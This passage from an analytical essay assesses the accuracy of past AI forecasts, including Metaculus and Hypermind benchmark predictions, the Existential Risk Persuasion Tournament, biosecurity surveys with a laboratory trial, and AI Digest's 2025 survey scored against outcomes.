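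Forecasters could learn from the jump when they made forecasts in July and August 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared those forecasts with the June 2023 results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both results fell well inside Steinhardt's own ranges and those of the Metaculus community, which he judged slightly more accurate than himself. Hypermind's range included the MATH result, but its MMLU forecast was again far too low, even though its forecasters had an extra month to gather information.

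Steinhardt had noticed in advance that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU looked low, because he calculated that merely combining the methods behind two existing systems would give about 74%. His knowledge of how the systems worked gave him a reason to expect more than the crowd did. He also listed where he thought the gains on MATH would come from, and most of those sources did contribute, though he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. With only two outcomes, good forecasts could still be partly due to luck.

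Outsiders also had to guess what AI companies had built but not announced. One participant declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### Scores since 2023

There appears to be no comparable published scoring from 2025 or 2026 for AI questions on Metaculus or on prediction markets. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews Metaculus' recent analyses, which instead compare AI systems with people as forecasters of world events. The figures above therefore describe how people forecast AI before most of its recent progress.

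Slow resolution is one obstacle. Metaculus' own version of the MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed in June 2025 and was due to resolve that August, but its page lists it as waiting to be resolved. Readers of Steinhardt's post had already disagreed about whether a system that ran computer code should count, given that the human contests ban calculators. Dillon had a similar experience when someone who had written many overdue AI questions promised in 2021 to resolve up to 40 of them but hadn't done so eighteen months later.

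In the summer of 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). If such agents also forecast AI questions, the human crowd's record from 2023 will be a poorer guide to Metaculus's future accuracy.

### Dates for general AI

The most quoted forecast on Metaculus is its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a very wide range of intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median fell from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten in 2025, and notes that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. In early 2026, the median was 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Metaculus' list of questions showed October 2032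 in late July, so almost all of the movement happened before 2026.

Metaculus users can update their AGI forecasts every day, so the community's date follows the news much faster than a survey does. It is a good record of what users currently think, but a change in the date doesn't by itself show that the forecasts have improved, which is also true of the survey dates for HLMI. Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open, so if AGI arrives in 2032, the forecasts from 2020 will count against the community even though its later ones were close.

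The date questions that have already resolved can't settle the matter either. Dillon found that in six of the seven resolved by 2021, the development had come earlier than forecast, but questions about developments that take longer than expected stay open, so the first to resolve will mostly be the early ones. In March 2023, Metaculus had only eight yes-or-no questions on any subject with forecasts from five years before they resolved. The community's Brier score on those eight was 0.278, worse than forecasting 50% every time.

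## Experts and superforecasters on the same AI questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to AI specialists and to people with a proven record of forecasting world events, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). This allows a comparison of the two groups' AI forecasts, which the Metaculus record doesn't. The tournament was mainly about threats that could kill much or all of humanity by 2100, but it also included questions that the institute could check within three years, such as AI test scores.

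### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse these numbers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the experts typically worked on these threats in university departments, research labs or think tanks. They specialised in different threats, so a climate specialist counted as a domain expert on climate but not on AI.

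The tournament ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online and revised their answers, in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, participants read the arguments of another mixed team before making their final forecasts.

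Many of the 59 questions covered more than one date, which is probably why the institute later counted 172. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described horizons of less than three years, ten years, and 30 years or more.

The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions, to be paid once the outcomes were known. It also rewarded written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, rather than those that merely changed people's minds, because a convincing argument could lead people to a wrong answer.

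According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge on good answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports instead that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. This disappointed the organisers, but it makes the later accuracy results more informative, because if the groups had agreed about everything, no outcome could have shown which of them forecast better.

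### The four AI results

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of the AI results stand out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three are benchmark results, on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a multiple-choice reading test with long passages). Hypermind's forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. The fourth is from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to these outcomes.

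| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these percentages are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. If so, a group whose median forecast was exactly right would have given 50%. Both groups gave less than 50% on all four questions, so the experts underestimated AI too.

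The experts' errors were much less serious than the superforecasters'. If each group had been a single forecaster with these probabilities, the experts' 80% ranges would have contained the three benchmark results and missed only the Olympiad gold, while the superforecasters' would have contained only the QuALITY result. The experts expected too little progress but allowed for the possibility that AI would improve much faster, which the superforecasters came close to ruling out.

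The superforecasters had some warning about progress on the MATH benchmark, because Minerva's record score came out four months before the tournament closed. Metaculus users had adjusted well to the same news that summer, though they were forecasting less far ahead.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the Hypermind forecasts, compared the XPT forecasts with progress up to 2023. He judged that machine-learning researchers had predicted progress on MATH and MMLU reasonably well, and that superforecasters had again underestimated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites his work for a harsher conclusion, that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress on such benchmarks. The XPT percentages fit either conclusion, because both groups' forecasts were too low and the superforecasters' were much lower than the experts'.

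All four results depended largely on the same few years of progress in language models, so they provide much less evidence than four unrelated results would.

### Equal accuracy overall

The superforecasters' disadvantage disappears when all 38 questions are included. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th.

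This is partly because the four AI questions in the table are about a tenth of the total. If the superforecasters had scored half a standard deviation worse than the experts on each of them, they could have drawn level overall by scoring only 0.06 standard deviations better on each of the other 34, a difference too small to notice on any single subject.

The expert group also changed with the subject. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field, so AI specialists forecast AI and nuclear specialists forecast nuclear weapons. The overall tie is an average across several professions, so the AI specialists may well have beaten the superforecasters while specialists in another field did slightly worse. An official who wants advice about AI would be consulting only the AI specialists.

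The choice of questions probably helped the superforecasters too. Many of the 38, like many IARPA questions, were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured people who expected little to change. The institute's summary doesn't break down scores by subject, so we can't tell whether the superforecasters made up their losses on such questions.

On the same questions, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either of two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change forecast would have been badly wrong about MATH and would have missed the Olympiad gold, so it must have made up for these errors on other questions.

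The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which on a bell curve would lift a forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 84th. But there was only weak evidence that even the median beat a forecast of "no change", and no evidence that it beat the trend line, so extending past trends would have been a reasonable substitute for four months of expert debate on these questions.

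Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public whom the institute also asked. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put its typical member at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of the gap may reflect time and effort as well as ability, because participants made their final forecasts after months of discussion. The score also combines questions on every subject, so it doesn't measure how well the public did on AI alone.

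### The missing test of individual skill

The most direct test of whether forecasting skill carries over to AI would be to correlate participants' accuracy on the AI questions with their accuracy on the other questions. The institute's summary of the results does not include this correlation.

Comparing superforecasters with AI experts doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting skill, because the groups differ not only in their forecasting records but also in what they know about AI and perhaps in how fast they generally expect technology to advance. If superforecasters do worse on AI, their skill may still be helping them, but not enough to make up for what they don't know. Correlating forecasting records with accuracy on AI questions within each group would come closer to separating skill from knowledge, because it would compare superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with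 other experts.

The four results in the table would be too few for such a test. If luck mattered as much in the XPT as in the first season of the second IARPA tournament, accuracy on four AI questions would correlate with accuracy on the other 34 at only a little over 0.4, even if exactly the same skill determined both. The AI results also share a cause, which would probably make the correlation even less reliable. A low correlation would therefore be hard to interpret, though a high one would be strong evidence that skill carries over.

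### Climate technology and AI spending

While both groups underestimated AI, they overestimated progress in climate technology. The table gives their median forecasts for 2024 on two of these questions.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

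Here the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on both questions, but still far off. They expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. Superforecasters are therefore not cautious about every technology, and always raising their forecasts would have made these two less accurate.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was faster than either group expected, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slower. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood language models well enough to see what was coming. Alternatively, specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, perhaps because people who doubt a technology are less likely to make a career of it, and AI happened to be the field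 where that expectation was right.

Two climate questions and four AI questions are too few to show whether the experts had real insight into AI or were simply more optimistic. The difference matters to anyone using the forecasts. Real insight should keep the experts ahead, but if they were only more optimistic, they will do worse than superforecasters on any AI question where progress is slower than expected.

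XPT participants also made forecasts about the money and research behind AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these forecasts with the assumptions in a model of future AI progress from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. In this table, "experts" means everyone in the tournament who was not a superforecaster, including specialists in other fields.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch |
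|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on training | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

The two groups were much closer to each other than to Epoch, and early evidence suggests that their spending forecasts were too low. The computing power used in the largest training run grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Even if the computing power a dollar buys had doubled each year, spending on the largest run would have had to grow by nearly 60% a year. The forecasts cover a longer period, so a slowdown could still lower the average. But so far, the experts seem to have had little or no advantage over superforecasters in predicting companies' AI spending, though they did better at predicting test scores.

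### AI and the risk of an epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the comparison on a narrower subject, the risk that AI could help someone cause an epidemic. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology labs and think tank researchers. Most had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

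Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. For each of 13 possible AI capabilities, they then said how it would change that chance and when AI was likely to reach it. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments.

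The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met that condition. The superforecasters gave similar answers, whereas the XPT had found wide disagreement between experts and superforecasters about AI risk. Experts also thought that safeguards could cancel most of the extra risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

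Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to match the virologists too late, but the institute does not give separate dates for the two groups, so it is unclear which was closer.

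The mistake about the test matters for the risk estimates because, by their own account, participants should have raised their estimate for 2028 fivefold as soon as they heard about o3. A later survey by the institute suggests that forecasters did not react so strongly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same year. Their median was again 0.3%, although o3 had matched the virologists by then and the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is only a rough one because the respondents and the wording differed, but people may be poor at predicting how they will react to a result.

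### Superforecasters and virologists on a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether forecasters could predict the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the others to also use several AI models from the summer of 2025. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Before the results were known, the forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three.

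| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew their sample at random, this order held in more than three-quarters of the draws. However, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant at the 5% level.

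The superforecasters' advantage had little to do with AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and the virologists expected about 10. The two groups disagreed much more about how many novices would succeed without it. The virologists may have underestimated how hard their everyday work is for a beginner. Their error illustrates how expertise can mislead a forecaster, but it doesn't show that superforecasters are better at predicting what AI can do.

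The percentages work out to about five successes in the group without AI and four in the group with it. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helped modestly. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why even the superforecasters overestimated AI. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, a group of that size would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

In 2025, AI matched a team of virologists on a written test more than five years sooner than most forecasters had expected. But it gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory, where forecasters had expected it to help a lot. Experts tended to expect more from AI than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on the XPT's AI benchmarks but less accurate on the laboratory result.

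Sixty-five of the respondents forecast again after learning the result. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one success in a group of that size. Respondents seem to have relied heavily on the figure they had just seen, even though the models in a new trial would be a year more advanced.

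### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

One purpose of the XPT was to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well have distinctive views about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

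A weak link could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck in the accuracy scores would make any real link look weaker. A strong link is much less likely, because some sign of it should have appeared.

The accuracy scores also combined all the subjects, though a person's error on the price of hydrogen probably has little bearing on whether to trust their view of AI. The institute's summary does not report whether the people who did best on the AI questions were more or less worried about AI, which would be more useful to know. As groups, the experts forecast the AI benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters and were also more worried about AI. That is a reason to check whether accuracy and worry are linked among individuals, although many other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

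Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. This helps to explain the near-zero correlations, because people who disagreed sharply about 2100 could give much the same answers about 2024, so the 2024 outcomes could provide little evidence about which of them was right.

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when outcomes were less likely to embarrass them. They point to one sign of this: the people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. But the pattern has a more charitable explanation. Someone can reasonably believe that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than it was likely to be by 2024, and that belief would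 affect only their long-range forecasts. The short-range results can't show which explanation is correct.

The laboratory trial produced a similar result on a smaller scale. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had best predicted the trial's outcome, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. That difference is small given how widely estimates varied, with a quarter of all respondents giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more.

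Learning the trial's result also had only a modest effect. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Based on respondents' answers, the median would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the institute plans to compare accuracy over two years with accuracy over five to eight. On one of these questions, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he has, the experts' Brier score will be better by 0.15. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by only 0.008.

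## A one-year survey with known results: benchmarks, risk levels and revenue in 2025

The XPT's 2030 questions are still open, but AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, has already scored a survey that asked what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. It collected the forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Of the 11 questions, five were about benchmarks, four were about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models, one was about AI companies' revenue and one was about public concern.

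*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, while the final leaderboard has 413. AI Digest found them through social media, its newsletter and its staff's contacts. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, whereas AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers put the 50% date at 2042. AI Digest's definition covered only cognitive tasks, which makes an early date easier to believe. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of HLMI turning out extremely badly for humanity above 10%.

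These people chose to answer AI Digest's survey about fast AI progress, and most of them already believed in it, so they were more likely than other groups to expect too much of AI in 2025. AI Digest did not select them for seniority or past forecasting accuracy.

### Benchmark forecasts and results

The table gives the figures for the seven questions with numerical answers. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong solution written by a human expert, so scores can go above 1.

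| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
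| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change. These forecasts were also much more accurate than the XPT's benchmark forecasts, though AI Digest's respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and had seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT.

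The OSWorld and RE-Bench results in the table need caveats. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and judged the forecast fairly close. It later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about 6 percentage points to nearly 13. OSWorld's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score doesn't measure quite what respondents were forecasting. The RE-Bench outcome comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better if tested.

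The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% in the table was almost exactly right, but it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

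Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which puzzled Epoch AI because the respondents' arguments for a high score seemed sound. Some of them may have started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which would partly explain the error. Binksmith and colleagues point out that OpenAI had allowed o3 five attempts at each problem, while the survey question counted only scores from a single attempt. The best valid score at the end of December was 62%, so anyone who started from o3's score started about ten points too high.

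Cybench had the opposite problem. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had tested OpenAI's o1 model and measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to the right figure would have given a forecast of 72% and halved their error. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had submitted and found two other likely causes. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

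### OpenAI's risk levels

In 2023, OpenAI began to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The ratings described what a model could do before OpenAI added any safeguards. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

| Area | Change | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
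| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts on the three resolved questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and the score depends heavily on the question about weapons. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that this question would have no clear answer, but it was eventually resolved as "yes". Without it, the Brier score would have been 0.14.

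Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts make such weapons. However, the question was about how OpenAI would rate its models, not what people could do with them. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, found no measurable benefit for novices. A forecaster could have been right to doubt that AI would help novices in a laboratory and still have lost points when OpenAI raised its rating.

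### Why forecasters underestimated revenue

Respondents' most striking error was underestimating revenue. They expected the three companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was nearly twice that. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a fast-growing company's December figure is well above its total revenue for the year.

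Small groups on Metaculus also underestimated revenue. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) had a median of $15.7 billion from seven forecasters. Metaculus' second copy of the question (2025), open for eight days that February, had a median of $18.2 billion from nine forecasters. The outcome was above the 75th percentile for both groups.

One possible cause is that AI Digest gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Of the $4.7 billion, $3.6 billion was OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2024. By December, OpenAI had reached about $5.5 billion and the combined figure was about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* puts OpenAI slightly lower, at $5 billion.)

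The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion figure that respondents saw. The same multiple of the newer figure, $6.4 billion, is about $22 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap. But the newer figure wouldn't have helped anyone who noticed that the older one dated from August and so allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. If revenue grows 2.5 times a year, $4.7 billion after 16 months and $6.4 billion after 12 both become about $16 billion. Many of the written explanations assumed growth of two to three times a year, and even three times $6.4 billion is only $19.2 billion.

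Respondents may also have misread "annualized" and forecast total revenue for 2025, which was about $17 billion and close to their median forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, did misread the question this way and forecast $17 billion. But she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had probably multiplied the starting figure, which was already annualized, in which case the misreading would have made no difference. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, made the same point about the other respondents. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine referred to annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the other 22 were vague.

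A better explanation is that respondents expected growth to slow. The notes AI Digest gave them showed revenue growing faster than they forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion the following August, a rate of 3.4 times a year. Anthropic's had risen from $100 million in September 2023 to an expected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or about 6.3 times a year. Extending both trends to December 2025 gives about $18 billion for OpenAI and about $6 billion for Anthropic. The total of nearly $25 billion, which leaves out xAI, would have been less than half as far off as the median respondent's forecast.

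The notes also included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025. To earn that much while growing steadily from $5.5 billion, OpenAI would have had to finish the year at an annualized rate of about $18 billion, more than respondents expected from all three companies combined.

Their caution was still understandable, because companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger, and their own projections can be too hopeful. The Information (2025) wrote in the middle of the year that OpenAI's and Anthropic's projections "might have sounded crazy" when the companies made them. By mid-2025, Anthropic had passed $4 billion in annualized revenue, although its main projection for the year was only $2 billion in total revenue.

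Anthropic's growth accounts for most of the surprise. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $20 billion at the end of 2025, which leaves about $10 billion for Anthropic and xAI combined, ten times as much as a year earlier. A forecaster who assumed threefold growth would have predicted $16.5 billion for OpenAI and about $3 billion for the other two, which is fairly close for OpenAI but far too low for Anthropic.

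The combined figure also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy AI through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full price, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. The sum is therefore somewhat higher than it would be if both used OpenAI's method. This doesn't excuse the forecasters, since the question was about revenue as the companies reported it, but it makes $30.4 billion an imperfect measure of customer spending.

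Respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Every month, the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the share naming AI was 1.4 percentage points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about 0.2 points too low. Epoch AI suspects that most people chose a small round number. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses or worries about AI safety to alarm the public. Since the same respondents underestimated AI revenue, a general bias for or against AI can't explain both errors.

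### How often the 80% intervals were right

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and 111 to 149 of them did so on each question. The counts in the third column are calculated from the percentages Epoch AI published.

| Question | Intervals | Contained the outcome | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 127 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 129 | 86.6% |
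| OSWorld | 127 | 109 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 101 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 81 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 91 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 64 | 57.7% |
| All seven | 906 | 702 | 77% |

The overall rate of 77% is close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters, and far better than the rate for early Metaculus forecasts on AI, whose ranges were much too narrow. If the 906 intervals were independent tests, the margin of error would be less than 3 percentage points, and we could say with some confidence that these people were close to calibrated.

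But there were only seven outcomes, and 47 of the misses were on the same one, revenue. If Anthropic had grown more slowly and the three companies had finished the year at $20 billion, many of those 47 intervals would probably have been right. Without the revenue question, the total is 80%, so whether the respondents look slightly overconfident or perfectly calibrated depends on a single outcome.

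Treating each question as one observation gives a more realistic margin of error. The average coverage is again 77%, but the 95% range runs from about 67% to 87%. Even this range may be too narrow, because the five benchmarks all depended on the same few AI models. Binksmith and colleagues also found that people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to do so on most others, so a year of unexpectedly slow progress would have made the same people wrong on several questions.

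The total also doesn't describe any individual, and seven intervals per person are too few to show whose were too wide or too narrow. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave an interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

### Who did well

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy score on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, against 0.059 for the others, where higher is better. Individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the two groups 39% of the time.

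People who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results support both groups' dates equally. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that the benchmarks leave out most of what HLMI would require. AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI might develop and helped run the survey, notes that respondents as a whole got the benchmarks about right and gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI. It says that, taken naively, this would suggest HLMI is roughly on track for 2030.

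Some well-known people did very well. Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, whom Epoch AI describes as a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Three AI Futures Project staff members let the organization publish their names with their forecasts. Jonas Vollmer came tenth, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

The ranks partly reflect when people answered. Kokotajlo was one of 138 respondents, a third of the total, who answered before the o3 announcement, and he came eighth among them. Only seven of the 40 people ranked above him had answered that early. Cotra was one of the seven, which makes her third place more impressive.

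The published results can't show whether forecasters with a strong record on other subjects ranked higher. AI Digest asked respondents about their experience in AI, their expected date for HLMI and their view of the risks, but not about their past forecasting results. Wildeford's rank fits the idea that forecasting skill carries over to AI, but he is one person and he also follows AI closely. Epoch AI may have mentioned him and Cotra partly because they did well, and might not have mentioned a famous forecaster who ranked low.

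The three staff members' results are a slightly better test, because AI Futures Project reported everyone on its staff who took part and agreed to be named. If the ranks were random, the chance that three given people would all finish in the top 41 would be about one in 1,000, so specialist knowledge or practice in forecasting AI probably helped. The three did especially well on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than most respondents, and on public concern, where they expected a smaller rise. But as colleagues they may have shared ideas, which makes their results weaker evidence than three independent successes. Lifland, another colleague, also chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

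AI Digest's ranks depend on at most ten outcomes, several of them closely related, so luck must also have played a large part, as it did in the second IARPA tournament.

A forecaster can rank high and still be far off. Cotra came third of 413 forecasters, but according to her own review she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, expected public concern to rise more than it did, and forecast little more than half the actual revenue. She still placed third because most other forecasters also underestimated revenue. A company that planned around her revenue figure would have been almost as wrong as one that used the median.

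### How AI 2027 compares

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues included many specific predictions for 2025, which they graded early in 2026. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project's staff preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important than what AI could do. One result is also ambiguous because a graph published with the original scenario contained an error. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems,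 measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Progress on this measure was slightly faster than the scenario was meant to predict, but only 66% as fast as the published graph showed.

*AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by more than the survey respondents did. It forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. Its revenue forecast was much better than the respondents', at $18 billion for OpenAI compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. However, it was written several months after the survey and covered only OpenAI, whose growth was less surprising than Anthropic's. Its calibration also can't be checked, because the scenario describes a single course of events without probabilities.

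The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the update also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks. The scenario's largest error was again overestimating public concern.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

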